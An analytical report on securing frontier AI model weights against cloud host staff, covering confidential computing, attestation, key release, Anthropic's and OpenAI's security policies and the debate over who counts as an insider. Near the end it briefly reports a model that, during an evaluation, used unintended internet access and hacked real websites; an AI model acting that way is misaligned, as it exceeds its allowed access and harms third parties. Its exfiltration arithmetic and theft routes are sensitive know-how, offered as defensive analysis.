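An enclave on the main processor isn't enough for a large model, which runs mostly on accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and the feature shipped in July 2023, as Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

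### Loading a model, step by step

Suppose Anthropic wants to load a new Claude model onto a rented server with NVIDIA accelerators, where the host supports confidential computing. The steps below follow the general sequence in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

Anthropic first encrypts the weights on its own systems. It calculates the measurements of the program that will run them and adds these to its key service's list of approved software. Then it copies the encrypted files to the host's storage. A host administrator can see the files' sizes and copy or delete them, but can't read them without the key.

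Next, the host starts a confidential virtual machine containing Anthropic's program. The processor measures the program and encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The administrator can see that the machine is running, how much memory it has and which accelerators it uses, but can't read the data the program is processing. The administrator may be able to read the program's code, which does no harm if the code contains none of Anthropic's secrets.

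The program then creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key stays in the enclave. The program gets a report containing the measurements and the public key from the processor, and it gets further reports from the accelerators. The chips sign these reports with keys their makers installed during manufacturing. The administrator can stop the reports from leaving the building but can't forge them.

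Anthropic's key service checks that the reports come from genuine chips with the protection switched on, and that the measurements match its list. It can pass an accelerator's report to NVIDIA's service for checking its own chips. If the administrator had added a tool for copying weights to the program, the measurements wouldn't match and the key service wouldn't release the key. The administrator would see only that the server had contacted the key service and that the model hadn't loaded.

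If the reports pass, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back over the host's network. The administrator can record this message, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

The program can now decrypt the weights inside the enclave. It encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerators, which decrypt them in their own protected memory. The administrator can see how much data moves between the chips and can shut the server down, but never sees readable weights.

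### The requirements in Anthropic's paper

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out what such a system needs. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's servers, its network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker could be an outsider who has broken in, a rogue employee or the host itself.

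The system must let only the inference program read the weights and architecture, keeping out even the operating system on the same machine. It must also resist attempts to infer the weights from the deployed model. The developer must be able to confirm that the program requesting the weights is the one it authorised, and to trace where that program sends them. Without that tracing, an authorised program could decrypt the weights as intended and then write a copy to the host's storage.

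Inspecting the source code only partly solves this problem, because servers run a compiled version. If the host compiles it, the developer can't be sure that the host hasn't added something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Each company can then compile the code itself and compare the result with the version on the servers. On Bedrock, Amazon writes the inference engine, so it would have to show Anthropic the source code.

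The developer also has to choose where to run its key service. The host's own key service is the most convenient, because it can often already check attestation reports. But the host has physical and network access to that service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account at the host could also decrypt them by editing the rules.

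If the developer runs the key service on its own machines, it avoids both dangers but has to build the checks itself and secure a connection over the internet. It can also put the key service in an enclave so that the key never leaves protected hardware. The research organisation RAND in effect requires this at its two highest security levels, but some current enclaves make it difficult because they have no permanent storage for the key.

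Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for particularly dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A host administrator who found a way around the checks would then have much less time to use it.

The paper covers only inference. If a developer trains a model outside an enclave, a readable copy of the weights exists before the process above begins, possibly in the same host's data centre. The developer could destroy that copy after encrypting it, or do the final training inside an enclave. An insecure backup would also be an easier target for a thief.

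### Accelerators with and without built-in protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include accelerators in confidential computing. In the stronger design, the accelerator has its own enclave. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also produces its own attestation report and switches off debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing.

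The other design is for accelerators without these features. The system attaches the accelerator to the main processor's enclave and prevents other software on the server from using it. It can do this with special hardware controls, or by treating the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and the paper calls this design "not airtight". An attacker might, for example, learn something from side channels, which are indirect signs of a computation, such as its timing.

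Neither design covers the connections between accelerators. The paper treats the accelerator as a single device, although a large model needs several.

NVIDIA has extended its protection to these connections over successive generations. By Jang's account, the H100 generation doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training, while the later Blackwell generation also encrypts traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA announced its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors and encrypts the links between them. A rack that size can hold the weights of a very large model, so one protected area could cover the entire model.

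### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips

Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's own chips, but the evidence of protection is much weaker for those. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing at the accelerator level, and that more demand might lead Google to plan for it.

A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a "hardened TPU platform" with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave). Google runs its Gemini models on this platform to process sensitive data from people's phones. Google says that administrators can't log in, even in an emergency, and that the platform runs only software that has passed attestation.

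The two accounts are compatible, because a hardened platform can restrict access without the chip having its own enclave. Google's platform is designed to keep users' data away from Google's staff, whereas Anthropic would need to keep its weights away from Google itself. Google's internal systems check the attestation reports and provide the keys. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the reports later, but Google would still hold the keys. Whether Anthropic can use the platform for Claude is unconfirmed.

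Amazon has gone further in offering attestation to its customers. In September 2025, it introduced attestation for EC2 instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The customer records the measurements of all the software an instance will run, and Amazon's key service releases a key only if the instance's signed report matches those measurements. Trainium2 machines support this, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of an Amazon talk published by Kazuya.

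This resembles the paper's weaker design, in which the whole virtual machine is the protected area. In the talk, Amazon's speakers said the GPU or AI chip is inside the instance's boundary. But the Nitro System signs the attestation report, and Jang found no public documentation of memory encryption on Trainium chips. NVIDIA's H100 differs in that it can attest for itself and receive encrypted data directly, though by Jang's account it protects its own memory with access controls rather than encryption.

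Anthropic could keep its most sensitive models only on NVIDIA chips, but it would then have to run them without much of its computing capacity. If it runs the same model on all three kinds of chip, strong protection on the NVIDIA chips doesn't protect the copies on the other two.

### NVIDIA's division of trust

Confidential computing still requires the developer to trust other companies. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party in a deployment should be able to do.

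The model owner defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key. The host, as the platform operator, starts the virtual machines and keeps the hardware, network and storage working. NVIDIA trusts the host to keep the service available but does not trust it with readable weights, their keys or the memory of the running program. The host can still turn off the power or refuse to start the model.

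Another party supplies the confidential-computing software, such as the program that collects attestation reports. The developer relies on this supplier to measure the software correctly and fix security flaws, but the supplier normally shouldn't hold the keys. A key-release authority checks the reports and hands over the keys, but by default it shouldn't administer the servers.

Four separate organisations could do these jobs, but in a host-run service such as Bedrock the host may do several of them. If Amazon also controls the key there, Anthropic has to trust Amazon however well the chips work.

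### Nitro compared with an attested enclave

If AWS's description of Nitro is correct, Anthropic doesn't need an enclave to keep EC2's administrators out of a rented server. AWS offers a separate feature, Nitro Enclaves, to protect data from the customer's own users and applications.

Amazon's attestation for EC2 instances is also mainly a way for customers to lock out their own administrators. A customer can remove every login tool from an instance and then prove to another company that it has done so. This matters for Bedrock because the EC2 customer there is Amazon's own Bedrock team, which already uses attestation in Mantle.

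AWS would let Anthropic use its own key service with Amazon's attestation, but Anthropic would have to build a system to receive and check the attestation reports. Even then, it would be relying on Amazon to produce accurate reports. If Amazon as a company changed Nitro to copy memory and still report the approved measurements, Anthropic's key service would release the key.

With an enclave built into the processor and accelerator, the chip makers sign the reports, so the host can't fake one just by changing its own software. Anthropic would have to trust the chip makers' designs and signing keys, as well as its own key service. It would still depend on the host's physical security.

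| What protects the weights | Nitro alone | Amazon's attestation with the developer's key service | Chip makers' enclaves with the developer's key service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps host staff out of memory | Amazon's hardware and software | Amazon's hardware and software | The processor and accelerator makers' hardware and software |
| Who signs the report on the running software | No report needed | Amazon | The chip makers |
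| Who decides whether to release the key | Whoever controls the key service | The developer | The developer |
| Can the host get in by changing only its own software? | Yes, if Amazon as a company decides to | Yes, if Amazon as a company decides to | Not if the enclaves work as intended |
| Can it keep out the people who run the inference service? | No | Yes, if the approved software gives them no access | Yes, if the approved software gives them no access |
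| Sources | AWS | AWS, Kazuya | NVIDIA, Pattern Labs and Anthropic |

The third of these arrangements best protects the weights if the host, as a company, decides to access them. It doesn't necessarily protect them best against one rogue technician, since that depends on how well the chips and the building resist physical attack.

Customers can sometimes have an outside company check the attestation reports instead of building their own service. Google Cloud added support for Intel's attestation service so that customers don't have to rely on their host to check itself. The developer would still need to control the rules for releasing the key, because a correct report is of little use if the host can ignore it.

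### Bugs and tampering

Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't prove that it is safe. If Anthropic approved an inference program with a flaw that let an outsider read its memory, the chips would correctly report that the approved program was running, and Anthropic's key service would give that program the key to decrypt the weights.

The hardware can have flaws too. When OpenAI called for confidential computing on accelerators in 2024, it acknowledged that CPU versions had vulnerabilities and that it didn't expect GPUs to be flawless. A developer has to install security updates quickly and remove old software from its approved list. Otherwise an administrator could start an outdated version with a known flaw, and the key service would still accept it.

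Someone could also tamper with the system before it reaches the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about malicious changes to hardware during delivery, to a supplier's source code and to the tools that compile the inference program. Reproducible builds can expose some of these changes, but two companies that use the same compromised tool could get the same wrong result. An enclave can't correct for a chip that its maker has built or signed dishonestly.

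People who administer the key service are another risk. If one of the developer's employees can add software to the approved list without anyone else's approval, that employee can create a way to get the weights. The same is true of the host's employees if the host runs the key service. Requiring two people to approve each change would help.

An administrator can also steal the encrypted files and wait for the key to leak. By then the model might be commercially out of date, but if it could help someone build a weapon, it would still be just as dangerous.

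### The cost in speed and convenience

Encrypting data that moves between protected chips takes extra computing. For inference, the system loads the weights once and then uses them many times, so encrypting that transfer mainly slows start-up. If a large model is spread across many accelerators, the system must also encrypt the data they exchange for every answer. The overhead for OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest models isn't public.

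Confidential computing also makes repairs and tuning harder. To find out why a model is slow, an engineer may need the performance counters that an enclave switches off. The developer could reproduce the problem with harmless test weights, but some faults might appear only with the real model and real traffic.

The software was also immature as recently as 2025. When Stanford researchers built a confidential chat system on an H100 that year, they found no ready-made code that protected the whole path from a user's computer to the model. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how they wrote their own system for exchanging keys and checking the enclave. A service that must keep thousands of accelerators working is much harder to build than a small team's prototype, though large companies have since built such services.

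A December 2025 survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the market researcher IDC found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it, according to VentureBeat. But 84% reported difficulty checking attestation reports. The survey covered organisations in general, so it doesn't show how AI developers protect their weights.

### Physical attack

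Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some current confidential-computing protections. Chip makers generally reply that they didn't design these products to withstand such attacks. NVIDIA lists physical attacks and side channels among the threats its system doesn't cover.

Vulnerability to physical attack is a serious limit when the concern is host staff, because the host employs or admits the people who handle the machines. Enclaves may stop a remote administrator from reading the weights, but a skilled technician with time and equipment could still do so. Guards, cameras and rules against working alone remain necessary. Enclaves still reduce the risk a great deal, because far fewer people can tamper with a particular server unnoticed than can administer servers remotely.

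### What followed OpenAI's call in 2024

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for accelerators that could be verified as genuine and would keep weights encrypted until they were on the chip. OpenAI also wanted to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a copy would be useless on anyone else's hardware. Separately, it wrote that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians".

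OpenAI was clearly thinking about host staff, but it was describing what the industry needed to build. It called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and said the technology needed more investment to reach the scale and speed of large language models.

NVIDIA has since supplied much of the missing hardware, but OpenAI has published less about its own use of it. In a 2025 statement about its work with foreign governments, OpenAI said its model security included "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards". Those phrases could describe confidential computing or more ordinary measures, such as keeping keys in a security chip. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". That suggests OpenAI is working on the problem, but doesn't show what it has deployed.

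OpenAI's growing list of suppliers makes a uniform system harder to build. According to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI now uses chips or computing from AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as well as NVIDIA and several clouds. Jang says AMD's accelerators have no enclave of their own, so they depend on one in the main processor. OpenAI would need to check each kind of chip differently, or keep its most sensitive weights off some of them.

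### Do leading developers use it at their hosts?

Large AI services can run this way on another company's cloud. In June 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced that Google Cloud would run part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests too demanding for its devices. That part uses enclaves on Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Apple and Google also built open-source host-side software that outsiders can inspect.

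Apple mainly wants to protect its users' data, and the announcement doesn't establish who controls the keys to the model weights. But it is good evidence that the technology works at a scale useful to a major company, and that a host will build a special system for a customer that wants one.

In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run the models in their own data centres. Confidential computing on Blackwell chips protects customers' prompts from the people who operate the machines. According to IT-Online, it also protects sensitive code in Gemini. Google therefore uses the technology when it puts a frontier model on hardware outside its direct control. But this was a preview, and most of Gemini's traffic runs on Google's own machines.

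Cohere, a smaller AI developer, offers a confidential-computing version of its Model Vault service. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that enclaves hide a running program from the host's operating system and administrators. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that private services like these can also protect the developer, because the enclave that hides a customer's question can hide the weights too.

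Public evidence weakly suggests that OpenAI's main models weren't running under confidential computing. In April 2026, NVIDIA said OpenAI was running some of ChatGPT's most demanding inference on large Blackwell systems at Google Cloud. In the same announcement, it described a preview on a different, smaller type of machine as the first confidential-computing offering for Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. OpenAI's systems therefore probably weren't using a standard confidential service at that point. OpenAI may have arranged confidential computing privately, as Apple did, or adopted it since.

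Anthropic hasn't publicly claimed that Claude uses the system described in the company's 2025 paper. Irregular called confidential computing "promising" and "emerging" when it announced the paper, which fits a design for the future better than one already in use. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which describes the security for Claude Opus 4, highlights two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Those controls can make theft harder without an enclave, but they work best where Anthropic administers the systems.

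There is no public confirmation that either OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its main models in attested enclaves at a host, with keys the host can't obtain. This would be especially hard for Anthropic to do for every copy of Claude, because Google's TPUs had no accelerator-level support for confidential computing in late 2025 and Amazon itself signs the attestation reports for Trainium machines.

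## Do the developers' security policies cover host staff?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that enclaves keep hosts from accessing its main models, so their written security promises matter more. Anthropic's main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Whether these promises protect Claude's weights from an Amazon technician depends largely on what Anthropic means by "insider".

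### Anthropic's promise in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and groups the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution while still working out whether the model was that dangerous.

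The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic lists the attackers it aims to stop: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker).

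A footnote narrows Anthropic's promise about employees. ASL-3 covers only "basic insider risk", which Anthropic defines as risk from an insider who has no access to systems that process model weights. It does not cover "sophisticated insider risk", which comes from an insider who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it describes a person's access rather than skill. Even a careless engineer would count as a sophisticated insider if they could request temporary access to those systems.

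Anthropic had just widened this exclusion. The previous version left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. It reasoned that a weapons disaster would most likely require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they would more probably get one by bypassing the model's safeguards than by theft. It therefore concluded that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. That argument is weaker if the excluded group also includes staff at several cloud companies.

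ASL-3 also has a clause on "third-party environments," which requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the security criteria even when a partner with different safeguards runs them. The commitment therefore still applies when Claude runs on Amazon's Bedrock. But the clause uses the same list of attackers, so it doesn't settle whether that list includes Amazon's staff.

### Habryka's argument

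Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. His argument starts from the corporate espionage teams that Anthropic had promised to withstand, which he assumes include any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

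Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights must be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at a host approved a theft, the host's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, or send the traffic meant to set up a new server to a different machine instead. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in the buildings or tamper-proof records of who touched the servers.

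Habryka argued that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty, and cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference. The paper describes measures that would make such an attack much harder, but most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres.

Habryka complained that Anthropic's hosting arrangements didn't seem to meet a specific promise the company had made, but didn't call the hosting reckless or predict a theft.

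Some of this is guesswork, especially about cameras and logs. But an Amazon executive might not need a team in the data centre, because Amazon could change its own software or permissions. This makes Habryka's conclusion about a decision by the company stronger than the argument about physical access alone. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that one technician could do it.

### Anthropic's replies

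Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the clouds. Clinton wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named and would have been in violation if it had. Clinton declined to discuss particular partnerships.

This reply makes it unlikely that Anthropic had quietly exempted its hosts from ASL-3. But it doesn't answer the main objection, because if ASL-3 covers a cloud, its exclusions apply there too. Habryka asked whether a host's data centres could withstand an attempt supported by a senior executive. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

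Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, also said that the change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve of it. He also thought it natural to treat people with authorised access as one group, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a developer already has a commercial interest in vetting them and keeping their number small.

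Karnofsky's main worry about models of that generation was that individuals or small terrorist groups would misuse them. On that view, a theft by Amazon would add little to the danger. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, because Amazon would want the weights for commercial reasons and would have good reason to keep them secret. But most corporate espionage teams have the same motives, and Anthropic had explicitly promised protection against those teams.

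Habryka pointed out that the footnote concerns access to *systems* that process weights, which many people at a host have in some form. Karnofsky had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and didn't know why the footnote was worded differently, even after asking around. Karnofsky guessed that other people who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but wasn't confident.

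Karnofsky's final position, narrower than the first reply, was that partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights are in scope, and that Anthropic is protected against them. Including them makes the promise more valuable to the public and much harder to keep. Habryka doubted that Anthropic was keeping it.

### Who counts as an insider?

The policy's text mostly supports Habryka's view that "insiders" means Anthropic's own people. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion by pointing to the small number of employees who could steal a model. The requirements for ASL-2, the level below, cover vendors and suppliers under "supply chain" and Anthropic's insider-risk programme under "workforce".

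Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on implementing ASL-3, supports the same reading, because it classes an attack on a cloud provider as a supply-chain attack. But the report requires partners to have "insider threat protections", which suggests that Anthropic regards host staff as insiders of some kind, if only at their own companies. The footnote's definition is also based on a person's access and doesn't mention their employer.

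RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Anthropic cites as guidance for ASL-3, gives each side some support. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop: amateurs at SL1, professional but opportunistic attackers at SL2, cybercrime syndicates and insiders at SL3, the routine operations of leading state hacking groups at SL4, and the most capable states' top-priority operations at SL5. A commenter on Habryka's post quoted RAND's description of insider threats at SL3, "e.g., company employees". The "e.g." means that insiders could include others, but the commenter found that RAND mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

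ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. A key goal of SL3 is to reduce the risk from insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the best access.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider more broadly, as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Karnofsky cited this definition. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors and repair workers. A Bedrock engineer with permission to handle Claude's weights fits the definition. An Amazon technician is an insider at Amazon but may not be one at Anthropic, because Anthropic's own permission system may never have included that person.

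Most security teams define insiders broadly so that they remember to defend against them, but that doesn't show that Anthropic used the broad definition in this policy. Anthropic used the term for people it was not promising to defend against, so a broad definition would weaken its promise.

In this table, "covered" means Anthropic promised to protect the weights against that person. The columns show Habryka's reading and Karnofsky's first and final replies.

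| Person | Habryka: only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Karnofsky, first reply: host staff can be insiders | Karnofsky, final reply: the exclusion requires authorised access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
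| Host technician with physical access only | Covered if working for an espionage team | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Host engineer with authorised access to weights | Covered if working for an espionage team | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host executive who orders a theft but has no authorised access | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered, unless someone with authorised access carries it out |

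Under Habryka's reading, none of the attackers on Anthropic's list quite matches a host engineer who acts alone to steal Claude's weights and sell them. Such an engineer isn't Anthropic's employee and isn't part of an espionage team or a criminal group, but may be the most realistic thief at a host. The general promise to withstand "most attackers" might still cover them.

Another possible defence for Anthropic was its exclusion of about ten well-resourced groups that can build new attacks. Habryka rejected this because a host wouldn't need a new kind of attack, and because far more than ten organisations would qualify if Amazon and Google did. The first objection isn't convincing, since the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not the method it uses. Google could plausibly be one of the ten because it has a well-known team that looks for zero-days, but a smaller company that looks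 after a building for Anthropic wouldn't qualify.

Anthropic's rule was to settle unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and to try to clarify the text in the next update. Neither has publicly ruled on host staff. On the policy's wording alone, Habryka has the better case about who the insiders are. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic broke its promise, because "highly protected" doesn't mean that theft is impossible and the agreements with hosts are confidential.

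### Approval by two people

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3, and it describes two-party control in the most detail. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get another person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get the weights without deceiving or compromising somebody else.

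On machines that Anthropic rents, this restricts Anthropic's engineers, who control the software there. It doesn't directly affect the host's staff, who work on the layers below that software and can replace a broken accelerator without Anthropic's permission, so keeping them out depends on Nitro or an enclave.

On Bedrock, Amazon's systems control access to the account that holds Claude's weights. If Amazon has a similar two-person rule, the second person will presumably be another Amazon employee. The rule would still protect well against one dishonest engineer, but poorly against Amazon's management, because both people work for Amazon.

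Some of Anthropic's other controls apply only to its own equipment. For example, it allows only approved software to run on its employees' devices, which makes it harder for a criminal to infect an engineer's laptop. That rule doesn't cover Amazon's engineers, who use Amazon laptops with whatever restrictions Amazon has chosen.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that contain weights. A model's weights are far larger than the text of an answer to a customer, so a low limit can slow a thief without much effect on customers. In May 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until an intruder would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed.

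Anthropic hasn't published its bandwidth limits. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is two terabytes, so sending it would take more than 18 days.

A thief could speed this up by storing the weights less precisely, though the model would probably lose some quality. At half a byte per weight, the same model would shrink to half a terabyte and take less than five days to send. That might still be long enough for a security team to notice and cut the connection.

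The bandwidth limit doesn't work if the thief can lift it. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre, a terabyte would take about 13 minutes to send. Anthropic can set the limit on rented machines, but the host owns the network it runs on. A network engineer at the host who removed the limit would still need readable weights to send. The limit mainly protects against an intruder who has already broken into Anthropic's part of the cloud.

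On Bedrock, Amazon would have to set and enforce the limit on network traffic. The limit would also need to cover transfers inside Amazon, because someone who copied the weights from Bedrock's account into another Amazon account might never send them through the connection that Anthropic or Amazon was watching. It would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, although encryption should make that disk useless without the key.

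### What Anthropic requires of its partners

Anthropic recognised that its own controls were not enough. To satisfy the clause on third-party environments, it requires partners to have "equivalent security controls". They must use multi-factor authentication, require more than one person to review code, grant access by role, check that software hasn't changed, and keep systems separate. They must also log access, test their defences with simulated attacks, protect against insider threats, and control who approves access to model deployments.

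The requirement for insider protections is the clearest public evidence that Anthropic's security plans cover host staff, since it would make little sense if Anthropic were worried only about outsiders breaking into a host. It also fits what Microsoft and Amazon have published about their own rules, including temporary access and code review.

But the whole requirement is one entry in a summary table, and Anthropic gave no details of how it checks that partners comply or what happens if they don't. The listed examples don't include limits on outgoing data or a second person's approval for each request to access weights, although "access approval controls" could include the latter. Most importantly, the partner runs these controls, so they can stop a rogue employee at Amazon but depend on Amazon's willingness to enforce them.

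### The new policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

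The new policy drops the list of attackers, the definitions of insider risk and the clause on third-party environments. Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It can change the details as long as the measures remain at least as strong. The overall promise is therefore still in force, but an outsider can't test it against the policy's text as Habryka did. None of the four later amendments deals with hosts or insiders.

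Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to check that they fit the policy. This gives the officer a formal reason to ask what a host's staff can access. But the policy no longer contains the clause on third-party environments, so the officer has less specific text to check a contract against.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter about insiders. If AI becomes able to automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue strongly that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" can't use it to cause a catastrophe. "Other insiders" implies that some insiders aren't employees, which supports Karnofsky's broader use of the word. Anthropic also mentions contractors and even the chief executive, but not hosts. It says it can't commit to following these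 recommendations on its own.

For models this capable, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It makes an exception to this: companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but one could give Anthropic less reason to defend against its largest hosts, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models.

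### Weight security in the Risk Reports

Anthropic now describes its security mostly in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the new RSP, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes there, or track and report any noteworthy changes. These descriptions therefore commit Anthropic more than an ordinary blog post would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, again says that the company protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors", but not against sophisticated insiders. It still defines those insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had told Habryka that the next version should be clearer or better match the threats that matter. Three months later, Anthropic still hadn't explained whether an insider could work for a host, or whether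 access to a machine counted as access to the weights on it.

Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion changed. In May 2025, it argued that the risks didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against such insiders and capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid and makes the exclusion look less like a choice about priorities.

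The report's appendix on weight security lists ten notable controls, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing data. Some rely directly on the host. For example, Anthropic uses "cloud-native policy enforcement" to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which means the cloud company's software enforces the rule. That should work against a thief who has stolen an Anthropic engineer's login, but it offers little protection against the cloud company itself.

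Another control lets only approved devices managed by Anthropic log in to systems that contain weights. This can't describe Bedrock, because Anthropic's staff can't enter the account there and any device that logs in must belong to Amazon. The list therefore seems to describe the systems that Anthropic runs. It omits the 2025 requirement that partners have equivalent controls, but it covers only selected measures, so Anthropic may well still impose that requirement.

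But the weights were also on other companies' services. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It also supplied a version of Claude for national-security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic didn't monitor how people used the model. Users of those clouds need security clearances, and Amazon's staff there presumably do too, but Anthropic can see less of what happens on them than on its own service.

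Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, says concern about AI-assisted hacking was the main reason for changes throughout the report, including in the appendix on weight security. That doesn't establish whether Anthropic changed the exclusion for insiders or its requirements for hosts. Better AI hacking tools could make host staff more dangerous, because a technician with access but little expertise might be able to attempt attacks that once needed a specialist.

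The August report also revealed that Anthropic has an internal "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 makes rented machines more important because its weights are probably on machines that Anthropic rents from a host, even though Anthropic has no reason to give Bedrock a copy of a model it isn't selling.

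Another disclosure bears on how well Anthropic notices unexpected internet connections. During one evaluation, a model had unintended open internet access 141,006 times, and it hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. This is only indirect evidence about theft, because test environments may have much weaker controls than the servers that hold weights. It is still a reason for caution about a defence that depends on someone spotting unusual outgoing traffic.

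### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. OpenAI rates models on dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level must have security controls against theft. The framework describes those controls in general terms, such as layered defences and giving people only the access they need. It appears to have nothing like Anthropic's list of attackers, definition of a sophisticated insider or old clause on third-party environments.

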